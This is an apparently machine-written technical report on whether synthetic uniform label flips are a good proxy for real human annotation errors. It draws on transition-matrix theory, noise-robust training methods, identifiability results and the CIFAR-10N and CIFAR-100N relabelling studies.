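# Is synthetic uniform label noise a good proxy for real annotator noise?

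## Label noise, how it is simulated, and what a good proxy must do

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data. In supervised classification, a training set pairs each example (such as a photograph or a news story) with a label that names its class, and training adjusts the model to fit those labels. Some of the labels are usually wrong, and the noise rate is the share of training examples with a wrong label. Researchers have developed many noise-robust methods, which are designed to learn well despite wrong labels; *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) already reviewed 62 of them. To test a method, researchers usually take a dataset with trusted labels, flip some of the labels at random, train a model on the result and measure its accuracy on a test set with correct labels. The random flips are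 a proxy for the mistakes of real annotators, so choosing a method based on such a test assumes that the proxy is a good one.

### Where wrong labels come from

Frénay and Kaban list insufficient information, expert mistakes and encoding errors as causes of label noise. Cheap labeling is another cause in large datasets. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, name two popular shortcuts, which are paying non-experts on a crowdsourcing platform and using a search keyword as the label for every image the search returns. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, add social-media tags, machine-generated labels and the use of a single annotator per example. Language models are now a source of noisy labels too, and *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) includes labels that a language model produced without any worked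 examples in its prompt.

Two of these sources need separate names because they produce different kinds of error. Human label noise comes from people who look at the examples and choose the wrong label. Web label noise arises when images and labels are collected together, from search results or surrounding text. A person working through a fixed list of classes can only confuse one class with another, but a web search can also return a picture of something that is not on the list. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports such pictures in its own collection.

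Estimates of the noise rate depend on which datasets one counts. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites roughly 5% for real-world datasets, while Song and colleagues give a range of 8.0% to 38.5%. The ends of that range match two datasets that researchers use because their labels are poor. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) lists Animal-10N, a set of animal pictures, at 8% and Clothing1M, a million images from shopping websites, at about 38%.

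Deep neural networks can fit wrong labels as well as right ones. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, after flipping 40% of the training labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images. Later it reproduced their wrong labels, which is called memorisation. Memorisation lowers accuracy on clean test images, which Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, saw climb to a high level and then gradually fall.

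### Why researchers simulate it

Real annotations come without correct labels to compare them against. According to *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026), a study must either assume some proxy for the truth or use simulation. Simulation starts from labels that are already trusted, so every error in the training set is known.

Synthetic noise also takes little work to produce, since a few lines of code can flip the labels of CIFAR-10. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgements on 212,588 images to build a benchmark in which they knew whether each web label was right.

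The third attraction of simulated noise is that researchers can choose the noise rate. A collected dataset such as Clothing1M has a single rate, which they can only estimate. With simulation, they can make versions of a dataset with 20%, 40% or 80% of labels wrong and plot a method's accuracy against the rate.

*GAMR* (2026) and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) still report results on simulated flips of CIFAR labels, though both add real noisy datasets. Researchers occasionally check the proxy directly. *LARP* (2025), a study of how to filter training data before anyone knows which model will train on it, used uniform flips in its main image experiments. It then repeated them with crowdworkers' labels from CIFAR-10N (a relabelled CIFAR-10), found similar behaviour, and took this as support for its design. This is some evidence that uniform flips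 are a good proxy when measuring how much performance is lost by filtering without knowing the learner, but it doesn't show that they are a good proxy for other uses.

### The transition matrix and the kinds of noise

Nearly all simulations start from a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that an example of true class $i$ receives label $j$. Write $Y$ for the true label, $\tilde Y$ for the label in the dataset, $X$ for the example itself and $K$ for the number of classes. Then

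$$T_{ij}(X) = P(\tilde Y = j \mid Y = i, X).$$

Each row sums to one, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct label. The kinds of noise differ in what the entries can depend on.

Uniform noise, which many papers call symmetric noise, flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$ to another class chosen uniformly at random. Every diagonal entry of the transition matrix is $1-\varepsilon$, and every other entry is $\varepsilon/(K-1)$. The probability of a flip depends on neither the example nor its class.

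In class-dependent noise, the label probabilities depend on the true class but not on the particular example. Wei and colleagues describe two common forms. In the flip-to-next form, class $i$ flips to class $i+1$ with probability $\varepsilon$, and the last class flips to the first. In the flip-within-pairs form, the classes are split into disjoint pairs, and each class flips to the other in its pair with probability $\varepsilon$. Here are all three kinds for the classes cat, dog and truck with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Each cell gives the probabilities of the labels cat, dog and truck, in that order.

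| True class | Uniform | Flip to next | Flip within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 |
| dog | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.70, 0 |
| truck | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.30, 0, 0.70 | 0, 0, 1 |

Three classes leave room for only one pair, so the trucks keep their correct labels and the overall noise rate in the last column drops to 20% if the classes are equally large. The flip-to-next column has the full 30%, but it labels dogs as trucks, a mistake few annotators would make. Patrini and colleagues avoided this on CIFAR-10 by choosing plausible confusions by hand: truck to automobile, bird to airplane, deer to horse, and cat and dog in both directions.

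Instance-dependent noise lets the probabilities depend on the particular example as well as its class. Suppose half the cat photographs are sharp and half are blurred. Annotators label a sharp cat correctly with probability 0.98 and call it a dog with probability 0.02; for a blurred cat the probabilities are 0.42 and 0.58. Averaged over all cats, the row is 0.70, 0.30, 0, the same as the cat row in the two class-dependent columns, but the errors are concentrated on the blurred photographs, where the wrong label is more common than the right one. Matched synthetic noise, built to have the same noise rate or transition matrix as a set of real labels, can therefore agree with the real errors on every class average and still put errors on the wrong examples. Real errors can also depend on the annotator, and the simulation in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* also makes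 some annotators systematically less reliable than others.

The terminology is inconsistent. "Asymmetric noise" may mean flip-to-next, flip-within-pairs or a hand-picked map, and what Han and colleagues call "pair flipping" is flip-to-next. Atkinson and Metsis (2021), in *A Survey of Methods*, use statistical terms that go back to Frénay and Verleysen's *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (2015). These terms are noise completely at random, at random, and not at random, which correspond roughly to uniform, class-dependent and instance-dependent noise.

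Researchers also define the noise rate in different ways, which causes more serious confusion. Li and colleagues replace a chosen percentage of labels with a draw from all the classes, so some replacements match the true label. Jiang and colleagues exclude the true label from the draw. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) gives formulas for both methods. Under the first, a nominal rate $\alpha$ yields an actual noise rate of only $\alpha(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, so with ten classes "50% noise" means 45% wrong labels. At a nominal 90%, the first method still gives the correct label 19% of the time and each wrong label 9%, so a model can learn from the data, whereas the second makes all ten labels equally likely and the training labels carry no information.

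### The methods under test

Standard training minimises cross-entropy, the loss $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the label in the dataset. Its gradient contains the factor $1/p_y$, so examples whose labels get a low probability have the most influence on the model's updates. This helps when the labels are right and the examples are difficult. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, argue that this emphasis leads to overfitting when labels are wrong.

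Loss correction uses the transition matrix $T$. The Forward method of Patrini and colleagues multiplies the model's class probabilities by $T$ before comparing them with the noisy label, so the loss for an observed label $j$ is $-\log \sum_i T_{ij}\,p_i$. But $T$ usually has to be estimated. On CIFAR-100 with 60% of labels flipped to a neighbouring class, Forward reached 68.4% accuracy with the true matrix and 15.9% with an estimated one.

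Robust losses do not need a noise transition matrix. Zhang and Sabuncu's generalised cross-entropy is $(1-p_y^q)/q$, which approaches ordinary cross-entropy as $q$ goes to zero and equals mean absolute error, up to a constant factor, at $q=1$. Mean absolute error protects against noise because it gives no extra weight to improbable labels, but it learns slowly. On clean CIFAR-100, its accuracy peaked at 38.29% in 2,000 epochs, a level that cross-entropy passed after seven. Intermediate values of $q$ trade off robustness against learning speed.

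Sample selection is meant to keep wrong labels out of training. Co-teaching, the method of Han and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. In each small batch, each network picks the examples for which its loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them.

Early-learning regularisation (ELR), from Liu and colleagues, keeps every label in the training set. It adds a term to the loss that pulls the model towards its own outputs from before memorisation began.

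DivideMix combines selection with semi-supervised learning, which uses both labelled and unlabelled examples. It fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses, treats the low-loss examples as correctly labelled, and keeps the rest as unlabelled images. It also trains two networks, each on the division made from the other's losses.

These methods exploit different properties of the noise, so changing the type of noise may not affect them equally. Small-loss selection works only while wrong labels have visibly larger losses than right ones. Li and colleagues found that a brief warm-up with standard training preserved this separation under uniform noise. Under class-dependent noise, the network quickly fitted the wrong labels with high confidence and most losses fell to nearly zero, so the method needed an added penalty on confident predictions.

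### Three tests of a proxy

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score measures performance on one dataset and one learning problem, and that any wider conclusion needs further assumptions with their own evidence. Simulated label noise has three such assumptions to test, and some can hold while others fail.

One requirement is that the simulated errors should resemble the real ones. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) measures this with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of label probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance can differ depending on whether errors are compared over a whole class or on a single example. In the cat example, class-dependent noise with the row 0.70,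 0.30, 0 is at distance 0 from the annotators' errors on cats as a class, but 0.28 from their errors on any single photograph, sharp or blurred.

A good proxy must also do as much damage as real noise at the same noise rate. This report compares the damage using the accuracy gap, which is clean-test accuracy after training on synthetic noise minus clean-test accuracy after training on real noise. A positive gap means that the real errors did more harm. This gap differs from the usual one between a model's training and test accuracy, and from the one Song and colleagues use, which is the difference in test accuracy between a model trained on clean labels and one trained on noisy labels.

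The last is the method ranking, the order of methods by clean-test accuracy on one benchmark. The proxy passes if the ranking is the same under simulated and real noise, even if the accuracies differ.

Two invented cases show how the damage test and the ranking test can disagree. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the noise rate is the same throughout.

| Case | Method | Accuracy, uniform noise | Accuracy, human noise | Accuracy gap |
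|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| 1 | B | 85 | 75 | 10 |
| 2 | A | 86 | 85 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 85 | 86 | −1 |

In case 1, uniform noise badly understates the damage but still ranks the better method first. In case 2, it predicts each accuracy to within a point, and the average gap is zero, yet it ranks the wrong method first. Method A's lead over B on real noise equals its lead on synthetic noise minus the difference between the two methods' gaps, so the order flips when that difference exceeds the synthetic lead. A large gap that all methods share therefore doesn't affect the ranking, but small gaps that vary between methods can change it when the methods' accuracies are close. Passing the damage test would guarantee the right ranking only if every gap were exactly zero.

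Which test matters most depends on how the proxy is used. Someone choosing a training method needs the proxy to rank methods as real noise would. Someone deciding whether to pay for relabelling needs it to show how much damage real noise does. Resemblance to real noise matters most to someone who wants to apply a noise-tolerance theorem to real data, because such theorems assume a particular form of noise.

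Changing the type of noise can affect methods very differently, even when both types are simulated. Han and colleagues tested seven methods on CIFAR-10. With 50% uniform noise, Forward with an estimated matrix came third at 59.83% accuracy, well ahead of standard training at 48.87%. With 45% flip-to-next noise, it came last at 6.61%, while standard training reached 49.50%. Co-teaching came first both times, at 74.02% and 72.62%. Someone using the uniform results to predict performance under flip-to-next noise would have chosen the best method but greatly overestimated Forward.

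Kendall's tau is a common measure of agreement between two rankings. It equals 1 minus twice the share of method pairs that the two rankings order differently, so it runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical orders. A proxy should not be expected to score 1, because real benchmarks do not fully agree with each other either. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of data tables that contain text, estimates a tau of about 0.86 between two benchmarks of 54 datasets each. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark of library-cataloguing tasks, similarly compares its ranking of 24 models with the rankings from two natural collections, and then compares the result with the correlation of 0.958 between those two collections.

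Model rankings have sometimes held steady when scores changed. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports results on recreated test sets for ImageNet, a large image collection. On one of them, the thirteen best models lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points, and none moved by more than one place. This gives some support to the ranking test, but the comparison is loose because those models had already been trained and only the test set was new. Changing the label noise alters the training data, so every method produces a different model. *Position* (2025) adds that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which is a reason to measure the agreement between simulated and real label noise directly.

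## What theory says about uniform and example-dependent errors

With enough data and a suitable loss, a learner that ignores uniform noise can provably still find the best classifier, even when most of the labels are wrong. This works because the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. When annotators favour a particular wrong answer on particular examples, a much lower noise rate can lead the same learner to a worse classifier.

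### Why uniform errors leave the best classifier unchanged

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), credit Angluin and Laird with proposing random label flips for two-class problems in 1988. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended earlier two-class tolerance results to any number of classes. Their condition concerns the loss $L(f(x), j)$, which is the penalty for the output of classifier $f$ on example $x$ when the label is $j$. A loss is symmetric if the penalties for all $K$ labels add up to the same constant, whatever the classifier outputs:

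$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} L(f(x), j) = C.$$

Let $R(f)$ be the clean risk, meaning the average loss over the whole population with correct labels. Under uniform noise at rate $\varepsilon$, each wrong label has probability $\varepsilon/(K-1)$. The losses on the wrong labels add up to $C$ minus the loss on the right one, so the risk on noisy labels is

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = (1-\varepsilon)R(f) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1}\big(C - R(f)\big) = \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon K}{K-1}\Big)R(f) + \frac{\varepsilon C}{K-1}.$$

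The last term is the same for every classifier, and the factor in front of $R(f)$ is positive when $\varepsilon < (K-1)/K$. Noise therefore shrinks the differences in risk between classifiers without changing their order, so the classifier with the lowest risk on noisy labels also has the lowest risk on clean ones.

With ten classes and a uniform noise rate of 40%, a clear photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat" 60% of the time and gets each of the nine wrong labels about 4.4% of the time. "Cat" can also remain the most likely label when the photograph is ambiguous. If a photograph has a 55% chance of showing a cat and a 45% chance of showing a dog, its noisy label is "cat" 35% of the time, "dog" 29% of the time, and each other class 4.4% of the time. The noise reduces the lead of "cat" over "dog" from 10 percentage points to 5.6.

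Classification error, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and mean absolute error are both symmetric. Ghosh and colleagues write mean absolute error as $2 - 2p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the label, so with ten classes the losses over the ten labels always add up to 18. Cross-entropy is not symmetric. Its losses add up to 23.0 if the model gives every class a probability of 0.1, but to 41.5 if it gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. With cross-entropy, uniform noise therefore adds a penalty for confident predictions. Squared error is an intermediate case, because its total varies but stays between 9 and 18.

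Cross-entropy can still work under uniform noise. With unlimited data, a very flexible model would learn the noisy probabilities, 0.6 and 0.044 in the cat example, and its top choice would still be right. With a symmetric loss, the guarantee also holds for a restricted set of classifiers, such as linear ones, that can't reproduce those probabilities.

The equation preserves the order of all classifiers, not just which one is best. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses this property to explain why minimising error on randomly flipped labels works with two classes. The property also means that someone with a large validation set containing uniform errors can still identify the most accurate of several trained models. But the equation compares only fixed classifiers, so it does not show that uniform noise ranks training methods as human noise would.

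### Errors that depend on the class

Natarajan and colleagues worked out what happens with two classes when the noise rates differ. Let $\rho_+$ be the share of positives with a negative label and $\rho_-$ the share of negatives with a positive label. With correct labels, the best rule is to predict "positive" when the probability of a positive exceeds 1/2. With noisy labels, a perfect learner instead uses the threshold

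$$\frac{1/2 - \rho_-}{1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-}.$$

Equal noise rates in both classes leave the threshold for predicting "positive" at a true probability of 1/2. If annotators mislabel 40% of positives and no negatives, the threshold rises to 0.83, and the learner classifies an example with a 75% chance of being positive as negative. The shift can change predictions for ambiguous examples but not for clear-cut ones.

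This damage can be repaired when the noise rates are known. Natarajan and colleagues proved that weighting mistakes suitably restores the correct threshold. In the example above, a mistake on an observed positive gets a weight of 0.7 and a mistake on an observed negative gets 0.3. For multiple classes, the Backward correction of Patrini and colleagues multiplies the losses by the inverse of the transition matrix. *L_DMI* (2019) presents a loss that is provably robust to any noise that does not depend on the example, even if the matrix is unknown.

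Without a correction, symmetric losses tolerate class-dependent noise only under stricter conditions. Ghosh and colleagues require that some classifier achieve zero loss on the clean labels, that no penalty exceed $C/(K-1)$, and that in every class the true label remain more common than any particular wrong label.

### Equal noise rates, unequal damage

Errors that depend on the example can do damage that cannot be predicted from the noise rate or the transition matrix. Suppose that three quarters of the examples in a class are easy and annotators mislabel only 3% of them, but they mislabel 71% of the rest. The average noise rate is $0.75 \times 0.03 + 0.25 \times 0.71 = 20\%$. A perfect learner of the noisy labels predicts the most probable noisy label for each example. The table shows how it does on this class when there are ten classes, every example has one certain true class, and the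 noise rate is always 20%.

| Pattern of errors | Share of the class it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0% |
| Same rate for every example, always to one wrong class | 0% |
| 3% on the easy examples, 71% on the hard ones, always to one wrong class | 25% |
| 3% on the easy examples, 71% on the hard ones, spread evenly over nine wrong classes | 0% |

The second and third patterns have the same transition matrix, so synthetic noise matched to that matrix would reproduce none of the loss. The fourth pattern shows that a high local noise rate isn't enough to cause harm. A hard example keeps its true label with probability 0.29, while each wrong label has probability 0.079. The learner goes wrong only where a single wrong label is more probable than the true one.

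That can happen only if the local noise rate exceeds 50%, so a class with 20% noise can lose anywhere from none to just under 40% of its examples, depending on where the errors fall. If the noise is uniform, the class loses none. Example-dependent noise can also be harmless, for instance if half the examples have a 40% noise rate and the other half have none.

A noisy validation set would hide the problem. In the 25% case, a model that has learned the annotators' errors matches 90.5% of the noisy labels in the class, while a model that is always right matches only 80%.

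### Where the errors fall

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, treat label noise as a distribution over the space of examples. They first derive a tipping point, the noise rate at which a perfect learner's accuracy collapses. For uniform noise with $K$ classes, the tipping point is $(K-1)/K$, or 90% with ten classes and 99.9% with a thousand. For class-dependent noise, it is $s/(s+1)$, where $s$ is the number of wrong classes to which each true class can flip. If each class flips to only one other class, the tipping point is 50%, however many classes there are.

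They then tried five patterns of example-dependent noise on artificial data, which consisted of points on a plane in up to ten clusters, some overlapping. They trained a small neural network on 100 points per class. Their GapMin pattern mostly mislabels points near the boundary between two classes, and GapMax mostly mislabels the points farthest from it. Both assign the most plausible wrong class.

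The GapMax pattern did the most harm, although the paper's abstract describes harmful noise as targeting decision boundaries. GapMax cut accuracy significantly at noise rates of only 10% and 20%, because concentrated errors in a well-separated region create a new boundary there. Errors near an existing boundary change the majority label more easily, but each change lowers accuracy less. For example, if a photograph has a 55% chance of showing a cat and a 45% chance of showing a dog, labelling one such cat in ten as a dog makes "dog" the more common label, but a learner that answers "dog" is still right 45% of the time.

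This result is weaker evidence about human error than it may seem, because Oyen and colleagues expect real mistakes to occur on ambiguous examples, such as a blurred image or a patient with contradictory test results. This pattern fits GapMin better than GapMax. Their worst case shows how much damage a low noise rate can do, but annotators who mostly mislabel difficult examples should do less damage.

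The CIFAR-10 experiments are closer to ordinary benchmarks. They used image hashes, short codes that are similar for images that look alike, to decide which labels to flip. In the class-dependent version, labels flipped to the classes that looked most like their own on average, while in the example-dependent version, the flips depended on the individual image. The table gives clean-test accuracy in percent at a 40% noise rate. CleanLab removes examples with suspicious labels, MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels, and symmetric cross-entropy is a robust loss.

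| Method | One wrong class, class-dependent | One wrong class, example-dependent | Two wrong classes, class-dependent | Two wrong classes, example-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanLab | 83.39 | 82.47 | 86.27 | 84.30 |
| MixUp | 77.77 | 76.14 | 86.33 | 78.30 |
| Co-teaching | 67.79 | 64.04 | 71.31 | 67.77 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 57.42 | 74.71 | 82.71 | 77.70 |

Example-dependent noise usually did more harm than uniform noise, but the difference varied a lot between methods. With two wrong classes, CleanLab lost 2 points and MixUp lost 8, so CleanLab went from tied with MixUp to clearly ahead. With one wrong class, symmetric cross-entropy gained 17 points and moved from last place to third. In each comparison, one of the six pairs of methods changed order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.67.

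The effect also depended on the noise rate. At 20%, accuracies under class-dependent and example-dependent noise were within about two points of each other. At 60% with one wrong class, all four methods did better under example-dependent noise, with MixUp reaching 41.75% accuracy, compared with 12.27% under class-dependent noise. This fits the theory, since class-dependent noise at that rate makes the wrong label the most likely one for every example, while example-dependent noise can leave the correct label most likely for some. These experiments include neither uniform nor human noise, so they show only that method rankings can depend on which examples are mislabeled.

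### How much signal survives

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turned these observations into a general theory. For an example $x$, let $\eta_j$ be the probability that its correct label is $j$ and $\tilde\eta_j$ the probability that its noisy label is $j$. They define the relative signal strength as

$$M(x) = \min_j \frac{\max_i \tilde\eta_i - \tilde\eta_j}{\max_i \eta_i - \eta_j},$$

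where 0/0 counts as infinity. For each rival class, this compares the winner's lead in the noisy labels with the winner's lead in the correct labels, and it keeps the smallest ratio. If the noisy labels favour the wrong class, the signal strength is zero.

Uniform noise gives every example the same signal strength, $1 - \varepsilon K/(K-1)$, the factor in Ghosh and colleagues' derivation. With ten classes and 20% noise, it is 0.78. In the 25% case above, where errors are concentrated, the signal strength rises to 0.94 on the easy three quarters of the class and falls to zero on the hard quarter.

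Zhu and colleagues proved a lower bound on error when label noise removes the signal from some examples. Suppose there are $K$ classes and the signal strength exceeds some level $\kappa$ on all but a share $q$ of examples. In the worst case, any method that learns only from $n$ noisy labels falls short of the best possible accuracy by at least $q(K-1)/K$, plus a term of order $1/(\kappa\sqrt{n})$. Minimising error on the noisy labels, without correcting for the noise, falls short by at most $q$ plus a similar term. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. A method can beat the lower bound only by making further assumptions about the noise.

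They also worked out which kinds of noise never change the best prediction. If every example has one certain true class, the best prediction stays the same if and only if the true label is the most probable noisy label for every example. If examples can be ambiguous, the only noise that preserves the best prediction for every problem is noise that spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes. The noise rate can vary between examples but must stay below $(K-1)/K$.

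This helps explain why new guarantees still tend to assume uniform flips. *rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) proposes a family of robust losses and cites annotation errors, crowdsourcing and web data as motivation, but its robustness guarantee for wrong labels covers only uniform noise. The method may work well on human errors, but the proof, even if sound, is not evidence that it does.

Zhu and colleagues estimated how much signal real annotators destroy in the noisiest labels in CIFAR-10N, where 40.21% are wrong. They trained two simple classifiers on features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, using the clean labels for one and the noisy labels for the other. From the classifiers' probabilities, they conjecture that the noisy labels favour the wrong class on at most 4% of images. Consistent with this, the classifier trained on the noisiest labels scored 95.71%, about three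 points below those trained on the less noisy sets.

If that estimate is right, example-dependent noise matters much less in this dataset than it could in the worst case, where a 40% error rate makes the wrong label more likely than the right one for almost 80% of the images. But a simple classifier averages over small groups of similar images, so it could miss some groups where the wrong label is more common.

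### Whether the labels reveal the noise

A learner that knew the transition matrix for every example could recover the correct labels even in the hard quarter. Suppose annotators label 71% of blurred cats and 90% of blurred dogs as dogs. A blurred photograph that gets the label "dog" 71% of the time must then be a cat, even though most of its labels are "dog". *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) relies on such a condition, which for two classes requires the two error probabilities to add up to less than one for every example, not just on average. Here they are 0.71 and 0.10, so the labels still carry information.

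The transition matrix is difficult to find. A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it would fit unlimited data. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives a two-class case in which examples of one kind are labeled positive 70% of the time. These examples could all be positive, with annotators mislabeling 30% of them, or 70% could be positive, with annotators mislabeling 10% of the positives and 23.3% of the negatives. Both explanations predict the same proportion of positive labels, so even unlimited data with one label per example wouldn't be enough to determine which is correct.

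Liu, Cheng and Zhang proved that three labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify the noise transition matrix, provided the matrix is invertible and the annotators err independently given the example and its true class. The proof of sufficiency uses a theorem by Kruskal, which in this setting guarantees a unique solution when $pK \geq 2K + p - 1$, where $p$ is the number of labels per example and $K$ is the number of classes. Three labels satisfy this for any $K$ of at least two, and two labels never do.

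*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) drops the assumption of an invertible matrix, and its result requires $2K-1$ labels per example for $K$ classes. That is also three labels for two classes, but 19 for ten classes and 1,999 for a thousand, while most training sets have only one label per example.

More labels would not necessarily reveal the true classes in the hard quarter, however, because these theorems recover the matrix only up to a renaming of the classes. Suppose every photograph of a certain kind shows a cat, but 71% of annotators say "dog". Even a thousand labels per photograph would not distinguish these cats from dogs that 29% of annotators mistake for cats, since the proportions would be the same. Identifying the true label requires a further assumption. The usual one, that the most common label is correct, is false for these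 photographs.

Researchers with only one label per example have to replace the missing labels with assumptions. One approach borrows labels from similar examples. Liu, Cheng and Zhang cite evidence that more than 99% of examples share a true class with their two nearest neighbours when the features come from a model trained on clean labels. When the model is trained on noisy labels, the share is mostly around 80% or higher. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar examples have similar transition matrices, while *MIND* (2026) builds each example's matrix from a small set of shared ones. These assumptions are plausible, but they don't remove the renaming problem, because if all the blurred cats resemble one another, a blurred cat's neighbours have the same wrong labels.

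Class-dependent noise is easier to estimate, but estimating it still requires assumptions. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* shows that the noise rates are not identifiable without further structure. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) assumes that the noise is class-dependent and that correct labels dominate the transition matrix.

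Uniform noise has one unknown, its rate. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that, with $K$ classes, class-dependent noise involves $K^2$ constants, whereas instance-dependent noise involves $K^2$ functions of the input. Methods that estimate the noise may therefore face a far easier problem on a uniform benchmark than on human errors.

### Finite data and deep networks

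The tolerance results assume unlimited data. Ghosh and colleagues also proved a version for finite samples, in which uniform noise multiplies the bound on excess error by $1/(1 - \varepsilon K/(K-1))$. Sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the data needed to keep the same bound grows by the square of that factor. With ten classes, that is about 3 times as many examples at 40% noise and 81 times as many at 80%. Even uniform noise can therefore increase error substantially when the training set has a fixed size.

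Their experiments show that the theory correctly predicts which loss is more robust, but not how much accuracy it will keep. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with mean absolute error reached 78.1% accuracy on clean labels, 70.1% with 30% uniform noise and 53.3% with 60%, even though both noise rates were below the theoretical limit. With cross-entropy, the figures were 78.1%, 56.0% and 30.8%. On MNIST, the easier handwritten-digit dataset, mean absolute error lost just over one percentage point at 60% noise.

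The theorems also assume that training finds the classifier with the lowest risk. In practice, training with mean absolute error is slow, and large networks can memorise individual wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training a whole network while ignoring the noise often does much worse than using specialised methods, so their method fits only a simple classifier on top of fixed features.

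Memorisation also changes how the two kinds of noise compare. Suppose two extreme learners have plentiful data from the earlier class with 20% noise. One predicts the most common label among many similar training examples. It gets 100% of the class right under uniform noise, but 75% when the errors concentrate on the hard quarter. The other copies the label of the single most similar training example. One copied label in five is wrong under either pattern, so it gets 80% right both times. Concentrating the errors therefore lowers the averaging learner's accuracy by 25 points and leaves the copying learner's unchanged. It also reverses their ranking, since the averaging learner leads by 20 points under uniform noise and trails by 5 under concentrated errors.

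Real networks fall somewhere between averaging and copying, depending on their architecture, their loss and how long they train. The theory doesn't determine where they fall or how often people mislabel the same examples.

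## What human labelling errors look like

The most detailed evidence about which images people mislabel comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because researchers trust the official labels of both datasets and have paid crowds of people to relabel the images. Unlike uniform noise, these errors cluster on similar classes and on particular images. But the noise rate depends heavily on how the researchers organised the relabelling, and some of the apparent errors are arguably not errors.

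### The CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N labels

Wei and colleagues posted the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each task contained ten images, paid $0.03 and had a two-minute limit. Three different workers did each task, and 747 people took part. Workers who completed at least seven tasks shared a $200 bonus. The researchers rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, such as choosing the same class every time, and did not use the official labels to decide whose work to accept.

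CIFAR-100N has only one label per image. In a pilot, workers needed five to six minutes to find the best of 100 labels for one image, so the researchers sorted the classes into 20 groups, such as fish and trees, and asked workers to choose a group first. Each task contained five images, paid $0.07 and had a six-minute limit. Workers could look at an example picture of every class.

The three answers per image in CIFAR-10N yield five sets of labels.

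| Label set | Label given to each image | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Majority vote, or a random pick if all three answers differ | 9.03% |
| Random 1 | First answer | 17.23% |
| Random 2 | Second answer | 18.12% |
| Random 3 | Third answer | 17.64% |
| Worst | A wrong answer if any of the three workers gave one, otherwise the correct label | 40.21% |
| CIFAR-100N | The only answer | 40.20% |

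Worst and CIFAR-100N have almost the same noise rate but very different origins. Each CIFAR-100N label is one worker's answer. Worst uses the official labels to pick out workers' mistakes, so no single worker produced the whole set, and nobody labelling new data would end up with a set like it.

On at least two thirds of the images that Worst mislabels, only one of the three workers was wrong. Together the workers gave about 53 wrong labels per 100 images, and these fell on only 40 images, so at least 27 of the 40 must have exactly one wrong label. A majority vote would have removed the error on those images. This fits Zhu and colleagues' estimate that the noisy labels favour the wrong class on at most 4% of images.

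### Which classes people confuse

In CIFAR-10N, annotators confuse trucks and automobiles about 25% to 30% of the time, much more often than other classes. When they mislabel an animal, they usually choose another animal. Each class has one or a few common wrong labels, and the rest of its errors are rare and spread fairly evenly. Wei and colleagues therefore describe the average pattern as a mixture of uniform and class-dependent noise. Uniform noise reproduces the rare, evenly spread errors but not the common ones.

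Errors in CIFAR-100N are concentrated in the same way. Most classes are mistaken mainly for fewer than four others, and about 20% of snake images are labelled as worms, and vice versa. Workers chose the wrong group for 25.60% of images and the wrong class for 40.20%, so about 36% of the errors stayed within the right group, compared with about 4% under uniform flips.

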